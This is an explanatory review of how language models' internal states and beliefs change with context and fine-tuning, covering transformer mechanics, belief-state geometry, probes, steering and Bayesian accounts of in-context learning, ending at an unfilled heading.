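# How the internal states, beliefs and reasoning of AI systems change with new experience

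## What can change inside an AI system when it meets something new?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. New information can enter it through its context or its weights. The context is the text the model has in view when it computes its next output, including its own earlier output. The weights are the learned numbers, usually billions of them, that define the network. They stay fixed during ordinary use and change only when somebody trains the model further on new data, which is called fine-tuning. When the context alone changes a model's behaviour, researchers call this in-context learning. Chlon and Huang (2026) make the same distinction in *When Thoughts Become Memory*. A model with fixed weights recomputes its memory of the context each time it runs, whereas fine-tuning writes the data into the network.

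Suppose a ferry company appoints a new director and issues a press release with the sentence "The new director of Halden Ferries is Marta Lind." A model trained before the appointment has no record of it. A user can paste the press release into a conversation, or an engineer can fine-tune the model on it. In both cases, the model may then answer "Marta Lind" when someone asks who runs the company. But the changes inside the system are quite different in the two cases, and so is what the model can do with the fact.

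### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers or close relatives of them. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation in detail. The model first splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. The vector at one layer and one position in the text is called a hidden state.

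Each layer contains two blocks. In the attention block, every position compares a "query" vector with the "key" vectors of its own and all earlier positions, turns the matches into proportions that sum to one, and takes in a mixture of the corresponding "value" vectors in those proportions. The feed-forward block then transforms each position separately. Both blocks add their result to the vector already there. For position i and layer l:

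x_mid(i, l) = x(i, l−1) + Attention(x(1, l−1), …, x(i, l−1))

x(i, l) = x_mid(i, l) + FeedForward(x_mid(i, l))

The running sum is called the residual stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that it lets each layer make a small update to what it receives instead of rebuilding the useful information from scratch. In the example, attention at the word "is" can bring in information from "director" and "Halden Ferries". After the last layer, a final matrix converts the hidden state at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a normalising step turns the scores into probabilities. Everything relevant to the prediction must therefore reach that one hidden state, as Herrmann and Levinstein stress in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). The system then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

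Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. Suppose a press release names Marta Lind as director but ends with a correction saying that the director is Jonas Berg. The hidden states at "Marta Lind" do not change, because the network computed them without access to the correction. The correction can affect only later positions, where attention can use both names. The system saves the keys and values of all past tokens in a key-value cache so that it does not have to recompute them.

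### Three clocks

Change in such a system runs on three clocks.

| Clock | One tick | What changes | What stays fixed | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | One layer within a single computation | The hidden state at each position | Weights and text | Gone |
| Tokens | One token read or written | The context and the stored keys and values | Weights, and the entries already stored | Gone, unless someone saves the text |
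| Training | One update on a batch of data | The weights | The network's design | Kept |

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) further divides ordinary use into reading input and the steps of generation. The two mostly coincide for a standard transformer in conversation, because each token it generates becomes its next input.

The order of the layers limits how a model can use earlier results when it processes later tokens. If the network works something out at layer 20 while processing one token, layers 1 to 20 have no access to the result while processing later tokens. When the model must repeatedly update a quantity, such as the state of a game, each update therefore has to happen in a higher layer than the last, and eventually the model runs out of layers. Mozer and colleagues note that some problems allow shortcuts that combine many updates in one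 step. The model can also write its intermediate conclusions as text, called a chain of thought, which re-enters the network at the first layer.

The hidden states and the stored keys and values are discarded when the conversation ends. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that each new conversation starts from the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts. Many products now appear to remember because they keep notes outside the network. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes assistants with persistent memory and research agents whose notes build up in the context. A saved note such as "Halden Ferries: director now Marta Lind" has no effect until the software puts it back into a context, where the model processes it like any other text.

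### The general form

One equation covers all of these cases:

s(t+1) = F(s(t), x(t))

Here s is the state (whatever the system carries forward), x is the new input, and F is the rule for how the state changes. This form comes from the study of dynamical systems. It is an empirical question whether other ideas from that field, such as attractors and stability, suit language models.

In a recurrent neural network, the older design for processing text, s is a vector of fixed size. Every new token has to share that space with all that came before, and whatever F discards is lost. In a transformer, s is the store of keys and values, and F appends to it:

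K(t+1) = [K(t); k(t)],  V(t+1) = [V(t); v(t)]

where k(t) and v(t) are the key and value of the new token. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, accordingly describe the transformer as a recurrent network whose state has no upper limit. They also tested how much of the store the models need. With a full context of 4,096 tokens, they kept only a fraction of the entries and dropped the one with the lowest attention score at each step. Three models of about 7 billion weights predicted the text of whole books almost as well with an eighth of the store. Answering detailed questions about research papers took about half of it. A growing store thus matters most when the answer depends on a particular detail, such as a name in a press release.

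Many models now combine the two designs. According to Shin (2026), in *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs*, the dominant open-weight families of 2026 alternate a few attention layers with many layers that keep a recurrent state of fixed size. In Qwen3.5-4B, 8 of the 32 layers use attention and add 16,384 stored numbers per token between them; the other 24 hold about 12.6 million numbers however long the text is. The two memories are equal in size at 768 tokens. For each token, a recurrent layer first shrinks its state by a learned factor and then corrects it:

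S′ = αS(t),  S(t+1) = S′ + βk(v − S′ᵀk)ᵀ

The term in brackets is the difference between the new value v and the value the state already returns for the key k, so the layer overwrites the old association, while a transformer would keep both the old and the new. *PrefixChain* (2026), a study of the same kind of model, warns that a fixed-size state can limit recall of details.

Shin stored each memory at lower numerical precision and found that different tasks relied on different memories. Rounding the recurrent state to 8 bits cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 0.600 to 0.345, although carrying the rounding errors forward reversed the loss. Rounding the keys and values to 4 bits left accuracy at 0.595. Finding a passage in a long text showed the opposite pattern. Performance held up with a 4-bit state and fell only when the keys and values were rounded to 2 bits.

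A state's capacity is a separate question from what the state should contain to make the best possible prediction (the "belief state" of probability theory).

On the training clock, s is the weights θ and x is a batch of training text. In its simplest form the rule is gradient descent:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t), x(t))

The loss L is large when the model gives the training text a low probability, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Training on the press release changes the weights so that "Marta Lind" becomes more probable after the words that precede it in the release. The rule has no term that makes the name more probable when a question asks for it in different words.

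In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash descriptions of fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, who directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". The training sentences put the name before the description, and the test asked for the name given the description. With the whole dataset in its context, the model scored close to the maximum. After fine-tuning on the same sentences alone, it scored near zero because it always chose names that had appeared at the end of training sentences. However, fine-tuned models did better than chance on reversed questions when the facts belonged to a larger coherent body of knowledge, and adding inferences that a model had drawn in context to the training data closed most of the gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning.

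Such a failure also does not prove that the fact is missing from the weights. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained small models on invented facts written as plain statements. For the founders of organisations, one model completed the trained wording correctly in 99.2% of cases, but a list-style request (of the type "- Capital of X:") in only 0.1%. A second model was first trained on five ways of asking about other facts. After identical training on the new facts, it scored 98.9% on the list-style request, although that form was absent from its training too.

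### Measuring a change

The simplest measure is to ask. A "belief" of a model, in the operational sense, is a probability or an answer that some stated measure attributes to it, with no claim about a mind. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether the notion earns its keep. They put 16 prompts to each model about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the outcomes of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For each case they inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, and they required the log odds of each yes-or-no decision j to rise with it:

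log[p_j / (1 − p_j)] = a_j + b_j log[z / (1 − z)],  with b_j > 0

For the most capable models, a value z inferred from some of the answers ordered the remaining answers correctly 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. In the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, so asking these models for a probability is a fair measure, at least for one-off questions with two possible outcomes.

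A model's belief depends partly on its weights and partly on its context. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and then asked for a probability, about half of the variation in the answers depended on the preceding reasoning text. A model's stated positions and its actions can also change by different amounts. Geng and colleagues record both a model's stated position and its choice of tools in a task where each tool implies a position. After GPT-5 researched political topics on the web, 1.7% of its stated positions and 9.9% of its tool choices changed.

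Token probabilities are a finer measure than the answer itself, because they can change long before the answer does. They also put the effects of adding a document to the context and of training it into the weights on one scale. Chlon and Huang measure the gain from a document as log₂ of the probability of the correct answer with the document divided by the probability without it. If the probability of "Marta Lind" rises from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 2, the gain is 9 bits, whether the press release is in the context or was trained into the weights. The result depends on which wording is scored, because "Lind" and "Ms Lind" are different continuations. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) scored the same states with bare labels and with full answer lines, and the results agreed closely but were not identical. Earlier studies disagree on whether the confidence a model states or the confidence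 computed from its token probabilities is more reliable, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) traces part of this disagreement to how those studies compare the two.

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's hidden states. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a probe for factuality. They showed a model yes-or-no questions with both answers and fitted a logistic regression to the hidden states at the answer. The probe separated true from false answers well until the prompt announced an "opposite day", when its readings reversed. It was apparently detecting the appropriate answer, which in ordinary conversation is usually the true one. After the researchers added opposite-day examples to the training data, readings on some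 topics still flipped in certain conversations. Whether these flips reflect a change of belief or role-playing is disputed.

Probes can detect information that never appears in a model's answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared a probe with output probabilities on about 1,700 factual questions, counting how often each ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. Across three models, the probe did 40% better on average. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer first even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. However, the probe had the advantage of training on about 2,000 labelled questions. Comparing a probe with only the model's top answer would give even weaker evidence, because the model's other scores may carry the same information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes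 a model that always ranks the same answer first while its other scores reveal the correct one exactly, so nothing is lost inside the network. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) calls for two further controls: the probe's reading must reverse when a minimal edit reverses the correct answer, and random directions must perform at chance.

Even a probe that passes these tests shows only that information is present. Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief-like representation to be accurate, coherent, uniform across topics, and used by the model to produce its output. Testing for use requires an intervention. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny transformers to close nested brackets. A probe could read the depth of nesting from the hidden states, but erasing that information did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions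 of the task. Blocking only the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points.

The gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses is narrower in a full-sized model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B into thousands of component features and removed selected groups while the model judged statements true or false. Removing features that mattered to both a truth probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Probes can also miss states that affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found hidden states in image models that changed the output when swapped, though probes recovered little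 from them.

In steering, an experimenter adds a chosen vector, often the difference between the average hidden states in two conditions, to a model's hidden states while it runs. Jang and colleagues steered the hidden state just before the answer in a model that had learned invented capitals from statements but could not produce them on a list-style request. Accuracy on that request rose from zero to 92% without any change to the weights. The weights therefore already held the facts, but the request had not brought the network into a state from which it could retrieve them. Successful steering shows that a direction can produce an effect, but not that the model normally relies on it. Lampinen, Li and colleagues also found that the same vector can have very different effects at different points in one conversation.

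## What should a predictor keep in its state, and do transformers keep it?

A predictor can discard anything in the past that has no bearing on the future. Let b be a summary of the tokens x(1), …, x(t). It is a belief state if

P(future | b) = P(future | x(1), …, x(t))

for every continuation of the text, however long. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, and Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, define the belief states of token sequences in this way. The complete text always meets the condition, and so, in this weak sense, does a transformer's growing store of keys and values. It is harder to say whether training also produces a compact summary, and where in the network such a summary would sit.

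### Updating a belief one symbol at a time

Hidden Markov models are the simplest sources with interesting belief states. Such a source is always in one of a few unobserved conditions. Textbooks call these hidden states, but this section calls them causes to avoid confusion with the hidden states of a network. At each step the source emits a symbol, with probabilities that depend on the current cause, and then stays in that cause or moves to another at random. The future depends on the past only through the current cause, so the probabilities of the causes, given everything observed so far, form a belief state.

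Let b(i) be the probability of cause i before the next symbol arrives, e(x | i) the probability that cause i emits symbol x, and T(i, j) the probability of moving from cause i to cause j. When x arrives, the observer multiplies the probability of each cause by e(x | i) and divides by the total, so that the results sum to one:

b′(i) = b(i) e(x | i) / Σₖ b(k) e(x | k)

The source may then move, so the observer passes the probabilities through the transition rule:

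b_new(j) = Σᵢ b′(i) T(i, j)

These two steps, repeated for every symbol, make up the Bayesian filter. The divisor in the first step is the probability the observer had assigned to x, so the filter also yields the prediction.

Suppose a source has two causes, A and B, each of which persists with probability 0.9. A emits 0 with probability 0.8, and B emits 0 with probability 0.3; otherwise they emit 1. The observer starts undecided between A and B, then sees 0 followed by 1.

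| Step | Calculation | Belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.50 |
| The symbol 0 arrives | 0.50 × 0.8 / (0.50 × 0.8 + 0.50 × 0.3) | 0.73 |
| The source may switch | 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 | 0.68 |
| The symbol 1 arrives | 0.68 × 0.2 / (0.68 × 0.2 + 0.32 × 0.7) | 0.38 |

If the same symbols arrive in the opposite order, the belief ends at 0.51. The counts of 0s and 1s are therefore not a sufficient statistic for this source, but the single number in the last column is. Each possible switch moves the belief a fifth of the way back towards 0.50, so older evidence has less effect.

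### The set of reachable beliefs

The mixed-state presentation of a source is the set of all belief states an observer can reach and the moves between them. Each symbol triggers one move, which has the same probability as the symbol. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a new random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point can reach only seven belief states, and knows the source's position in the cycle after at most three symbols.

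Some of these beliefs give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones. After "01" the random bit must come next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the symbol after that is certain to be 0. After "10" the observer is split evenly between two positions. The next symbol is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 1 with probability 0.75. A state that stored only the next-symbol probabilities would merge the two cases and lose information needed to predict the second symbol.

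Other sources have infinitely many reachable beliefs. With three causes, a belief is three probabilities that sum to one, which can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one cause. Mess3 is a source with three causes, each of which tends to persist and to favour its own symbol. Seeing one of the three symbols changes every possible belief, and this maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, shifted towards one corner. There are three copies after one symbol, nine smaller ones after two, and 3ⁿ after n. If the copies leave gaps between them, the reachable beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that recurs at ever smaller scales. Predicting the source is therefore more complicated than running it, which takes only three causes and a table of probabilities.

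### Fractals in the residual stream

The fractal is an unusually specific prediction, and Shai and colleagues tested it. They trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol in Mess3 sequences, using only the symbols as training data. For every possible input, they collected the final hidden state a, a vector of 64 numbers, and computed the correct belief b with the filter. They then used a linear regression, b ≈ Wa + c, to map the hidden states onto the triangle, and the mapped points closely reproduced the predicted fractal.

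A regression with 64 input variables might produce a pattern that is not really there, so the researchers ran several controls. A map fitted on 20% of the data still reproduced the fractal on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which keeps the target shape but breaks the link between each input and its belief, the map sent every point to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the model's predictions did.

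In Mess3, the belief state and the next-symbol prediction contain much the same information, so it is hard to tell which one a transformer represents. Shai and colleagues therefore used a source that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. It has 36 belief states, many with identical next-symbol probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations closely followed distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but only weakly followed those between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). However, no single layer contained the whole belief state, as the regression succeeded only when the researchers joined the hidden states of all layers into one vector.

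The linear encoding of beliefs is also an empirical finding. Shai and colleagues cite another researcher's hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. They did not intervene on the network in their own experiment, so how it computes or uses the beliefs remained an open question.

### How attention approximates a step-by-step rule

The Bayesian filter is recursive, since each update starts from the result of the last. An attention block processes all positions at once and can only add up contributions from earlier tokens. In Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, the proposed solution is a sum in which each past symbol makes its own correction, as if the others had never occurred:

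belief ≈ P(cause) + Σₛ [P(cause now | symbol at s) − P(cause)]

In the example with causes A and B, the 0 adds 0.18 to the starting value of 0.50 and the 1 subtracts 0.28, giving 0.40, close to the exact 0.38. But after three 0s in a row, the filter gives 0.90 and the sum gives 1.05, which is too large to be a probability. The sum counts every piece of evidence at full strength, while the filter changes the belief less and less as it nears certainty.

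Piotrowski and colleagues found this distorted version inside one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. After the attention block, the hidden states formed a fractal that resembled the one the sum predicts rather than the correct one. The value vectors pointed towards the corners of a triangle, one for each symbol. The attention proportions shrank with distance as (1 − 3x)ⁿ, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other causes and n is the number of steps back. Evidence fades at the same rate in Mess3. The feed-forward block then stretched and compressed the distorted fractal into the correct one, but the researchers have no formula for how it does this. The predicted shape matched best for sources whose symbols were moderately informative.

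The theory also predicted that one attention head (a unit that computes a single set of attention proportions) would not be enough when x exceeds one third. The source then changes so readily that a symbol counts for a cause at one step and against it at the next, so the symbol's contribution has to alternate in sign. A single head cannot produce this alternation because attention proportions cannot be negative. As predicted, a transformer with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and made worse predictions. A transformer with two heads, whose value vectors pointed in opposite directions, learned the alternating pattern. Because the theory specifies the attention proportions, value vectors and number of heads in advance, these results support it much more strongly than a good regression fit could.

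### Does next-token training guarantee a compact state?

Shai and colleagues argue that a model has to retain any distinction that will eventually affect a prediction, even if it makes no difference to the next token. This is provably true of a recurrent network, which retains nothing of the past outside its state. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to show that a transformer need not keep every such distinction in its current state, because it can look back at earlier positions.

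Suppose a language has only two texts, ACA and BCB, which are equally likely. C always follows the first letter, so the final hidden state at the first position can be the same for A and for B. When the model reaches C, attention can retrieve the first letter from a lower layer, and the model predicts the last letter perfectly. Such a model's loss is as low as possible, yet its final hidden state at the first position is not a belief state. Training a model to predict several future tokens does not remove the problem. In the language DAA, DBB, SAB, SBA, the first letter determines whether the other two match, but each of those two, taken alone, is equally likely to be A or B whatever the first letter is. A model that predicts each position separately can again leave the first letter out of its final hidden state.

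The counterexample is compatible with the experiments because it concerns only the vector that feeds the output. In the three-bit task, the belief state was missing from the final layer and spread over the others, which Hu and colleagues describe as a non-compact belief state. Transformers trained to predict the next token can therefore hold a belief state without gathering it in one place.

Other training objectives do force the model to gather this information in a single hidden state. Hu and colleagues add a second encoder that reads the end of the text backwards, and prove that a perfectly trained model of this kind has a belief state in its forward encoding. Teoh and colleagues use next-latent prediction, which needs less computation. During training, a small extra network predicts the transformer's next hidden state from its current one and the next token. If this and the next-token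 prediction are both correct, a single hidden state is enough to generate the rest of the text, by repeatedly predicting a token and updating the state. That hidden state therefore determines the probabilities of all possible continuations, which makes it a belief state by definition.

Teoh and colleagues tested the method on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan, where the correct state is the taxi's position and destination. All their models predicted legal next turns 100% of the time. The models differed when two routes led to the same junction with the same destination, where a model should continue both routes the same way, and when random detours replaced most of the model's choices.

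| Training objective | Identical continuations | Effective dimensions of the hidden states | Valid routes despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 65% | 160.1 | 85% |
| Several future tokens | 64% | 57.7 | 95% |
| Next hidden state | 71% | 52.7 | 95% |

Predicting several tokens also produced most of the compression and all of the robustness to detours, though it has no guarantee. The specific advantage of next-latent prediction was that the model treated equivalent routes more consistently, though it was still far from the 100% of a true map. In an arithmetic puzzle where planning helps, predicting one hidden state ahead raised accuracy from 33.1% to 54.8%.

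The gains were much smaller on ordinary text. The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web pages, and the average score on standard language tests rose from 58.8 to 59.2, while next-token prediction became slightly worse. The clearest practical benefit was that text generation became up to 3.3 times faster, because the small network can draft several tokens for the transformer to check at once.

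### Storing several causes separately

Real text has many causes at once, such as its topic, its grammar and its author's mood. If each of N causes can take three values, a joint belief about every combination of them has 3^N − 1 free dimensions, while separate beliefs about each cause have only 2N in total. Separate beliefs lose no information if the causes are conditionally independent, meaning that once the observer has seen a token, it can update its belief about each cause without reference to the others.

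In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a model on tokens that each encoded one output from each of five sources. The model received 432 different tokens, with nothing to indicate how each was composed. A joint belief about all five sources would have needed 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would have needed only 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the hidden states, and the five beliefs lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Models with hidden states of 480 numbers, large enough to hold the joint belief, gave similar results, so a shortage of dimensions does not explain the separation.

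The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer now has to judge whether each token is genuine, and evidence about one source affects that judgment and therefore beliefs about all the other sources. Keeping a separate belief about each source loses these connections and makes predictions less accurate. The transformers still compressed their hidden states to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. The hidden states stayed at that size when there was little noise, but with more noise they later expanded, and the transformers recovered some of the lost accuracy. Recurrent networks showed the same tendency less consistently.

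This preference matters for scaling beyond the 2024 experiments, which used sources with three to five causes. A full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than any hidden state has. Keeping a separate belief about each cause is one plausible way to compress it, though this loses some correlations between causes.

### From small sources to language models

Large language models predict artificial sources well from context alone. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 pre-trained models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights each, sequences from 75 hidden Markov models. As the context grew to 4,096 symbols, the models' predictions generally approached those of a filter given the source's rules. None of the algorithms compared with the models matched their behaviour across all sources. Near-optimal predictions also do not prove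 that a network maintains a belief state.

A rival explanation is that the transformer predicts from a short window of recent symbols. When Dai and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on a single source with three causes, its attention fell mainly on recent symbols, and its output weights almost equalled those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols. Because old evidence fades, such a predictor can come close to the filter. The sum that Piotrowski and colleagues found after attention is also a linear function of past symbols with fading weights, so both groups may have observed the same computation. However, a weighted sum of symbols cannot produce the corrected fractal found after the feed-forward block.

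The flat triangle is also a special case. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B numbers drawn from a normal distribution, whose mean and spread can take any value in a range. The hidden states for different means lay along a curve. When they steered in a straight line from the states for a mean of 300 towards those for 700, the prediction halfway was centred on 500, but its spread was much too wide. Steering along the curve largely avoided this error. A linear probe or steering vector can therefore misrepresent a belief that the network encodes well.

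With ordinary prose, the main obstacle is that nobody can compute the correct belief. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate after each sentence, from 0 to 10, how happy, sad or frightening the story was. Linear probes predicted these ratings from hidden states recorded while the model read the story without the question, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering the hidden states changed the ratings. The model thus carries a running assessment of the story that affects its answers, but without the correct belief for comparison, we can't check whether each sentence changes that assessment by the right amount.

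*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for belief states without choosing in advance what they would represent. Levinson looked for groups of features whose joint activity fills a triangle or a tetrahedron, then tested whether the position inside that shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature. Five of 13 groups passed at least one version of the test, and none of three control groups made from random features did. Three is a very small number of controls, and all three would fail about 29% of the time even if they were as likely to pass as the other groups. Only one of the five successful groups, apparently related to grammatical person, also responded to steering, and its score of 0.42 was not far above the best control's 0.36.

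The best-controlled test on natural-looking text is *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026). Jerpelea steered Gemma-2-2B while it wrote 400,000 short documents, using one of eight unrelated vectors at each token. The vector stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Because these rules and Gemma's token probabilities were known, an exact filter could compute the probability of each vector from the text so far. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million weights on the documents alone. A linear probe of its hidden states matched the filter's probabilities with an R² of 0.49 and identified the active vector 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the filter and 12.5% for guessing.

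Much of this success did not depend on the ring. A second transformer, trained on documents in which the vector could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same test. So most of the fit comes from recognizing the traces that each vector leaves in the text, and only the remaining 0.08 can be credited to knowing how the cause moves. The two transformers also did equally well on text before the first switch, where knowing the ring doesn't help, which is consistent with this reading. Jerpelea did not intervene on the hidden states, so the experiment doesn't show whether the transformer uses this partial belief state when it predicts the next word.

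## How does a model's belief grow as evidence builds up in its context?

The artificial sources in the last section kept switching between causes, so old evidence lost its value. Other properties of a text stay the same throughout, such as the task that a list of examples illustrates or the kind of person who is speaking. Every relevant line is then evidence about the same property, so a belief about it can build up.

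### In-context learning as inference

Researchers call such a fixed property a latent concept. If x is the context, y a continuation and c any of the concepts a model has learned to distinguish, the prediction of an ideal reasoner is

p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c, x) p(c | x)

The sum weights each concept's prediction by the concept's probability given the context. The weights follow Bayes' rule, as in the first step of the filter in the last section, so p(c | x) is proportional to p(c) p(x | c). The prior p(c) is the concept's probability before any context, and the likelihood p(x | c) measures how well the concept accounts for the context. On this view, a model that picks up a task from a few examples is identifying the task among those it can already do, rather than learning a new one.

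Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed this account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits them as the first to do so. In their example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". Biographies in the training text tend to give a name, nationality and occupation, in that order. A model that recognises this pattern will continue with "Polish".

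The prompt is strange by the standards of the training text, because a real biography does not jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can survive this mismatch when the training documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models. After n examples, the likelihood of a wrong concept c relative to the right one is

exp(n · r(c))

where r(c) is the average log likelihood ratio per example. If each example carries more information about the concept than the odd format obscures, r(c) settles at a negative value for every wrong concept. The weights of the wrong concepts then shrink exponentially, and the prediction becomes as accurate as possible.

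Small transformers and recurrent networks trained on synthetic documents of this kind learned from examples in their prompts. They learned better when given more examples or longer ones, and this ability depended on the documents having underlying concepts. However, the theory does not explain why larger networks learned better from context even when their training loss was no lower, or why the order of the examples affected accuracy.

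The set of concepts and their priors depend on training. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on three kinds of task, including predicting draws from urns containing different mixtures of balls. They compared the networks with two Bayesian predictors, one that considered only the urns used in training and one that allowed for any possible urn. Networks trained on few urns behaved like the first predictor, and networks trained on many behaved like the second. Networks trained on an intermediate number of urns started close to the second and moved towards the first as training continued. A weighted average of the two predictors, with three fitted constants, reproduced the networks' outputs almost perfectly.

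### An equation for the growth of belief

Nobody can list the concepts of a large language model or look up their priors. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, therefore reduced the problem to two alternatives: a target concept c, such as a particular persona, and its complement c′, which covers everything else. Their derivation starts from the odds of c against c′:

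o(c | x) = p(c) p(x | c) / [p(c′) p(x | c′)]

The two probabilities sum to one, so the belief in c is

p(c | x) = o / (1 + o) = σ(log o),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is close to 0 for very negative values of z, passes through 0.5 at zero and levels off near 1. Taking logarithms turns the product in the odds into a sum:

log o(c | x) = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

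The first term is the prior, which the researchers treat as a constant b. The second is the evidence. Suppose the context holds N examples, all of which fit c and not c′. If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to N. In practice, language models gain less from each further example. Earlier work had found that the loss on the nth example falls towards its minimum roughly as A/n^α, with α between 0 and 1. Adding up these terms for N examples gives approximately

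A N^(1−α) / (1 − α) = γN^(1−α)

Bigelow and colleagues took this step from Wurgaft and colleagues' work on small transformers. It is an empirical correction that does not follow from Bayes' rule alone, which would give α = 0 for independent, equally informative examples.

The last ingredient is steering. Suppose the log odds of c are a linear function of the hidden state, as the "linear representation hypothesis" implies. Adding m times the concept's direction to the hidden state then raises the log odds by a fixed amount, a·m, whatever the context contains. A shift that is the same for every context has the effect of a change in the prior. The complete model is

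log o(c | x) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The belief reaches 0.5 when the right-hand side is zero. If the concept starts out unlikely, this happens at

N*(m) = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

### Why gradual evidence can produce a sudden change

Suppose the prior log odds are −4, the evidence adds 0.5√N, and steering adds 2 when switched on. These values are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Examples | Evidence | Belief without steering | Belief with steering |
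|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 1 | 5% | 27% |
| 16 | 2 | 12% | 50% |
| 64 | 4 | 50% | 88% |
| 144 | 6 | 88% | 98% |
| 256 | 8 | 98% | over 99% |

Without steering, the switch comes at N = 64 examples, where 0.5√64 = 4 cancels the prior. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds halves the evidence needed, from 4 to 2, so the switch comes at 16 examples. Steering that subtracts 2 would delay it to 144. The same size of shift in log odds therefore moves the switch by 48 examples in one direction and 80 in the other.

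The sigmoid makes the change look sudden. One unit of evidence raises the belief by 3 percentage points when the log odds are −4, but by 23 points when they are 0. Doubling the examples from 1 to 2 adds less than one point, while doubling them from 64 to 128 adds 34. Researchers often plot such curves against the logarithm of the number of examples, where the belief looks flat for a long time and then rises sharply. Plotted against the number of examples itself, this particular belief rises fairly steadily. The model's most likely answer does change abruptly, however, flipping between 63 and 65 examples while the belief moves only from 49% to 51%.

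### Tests on personas and labels

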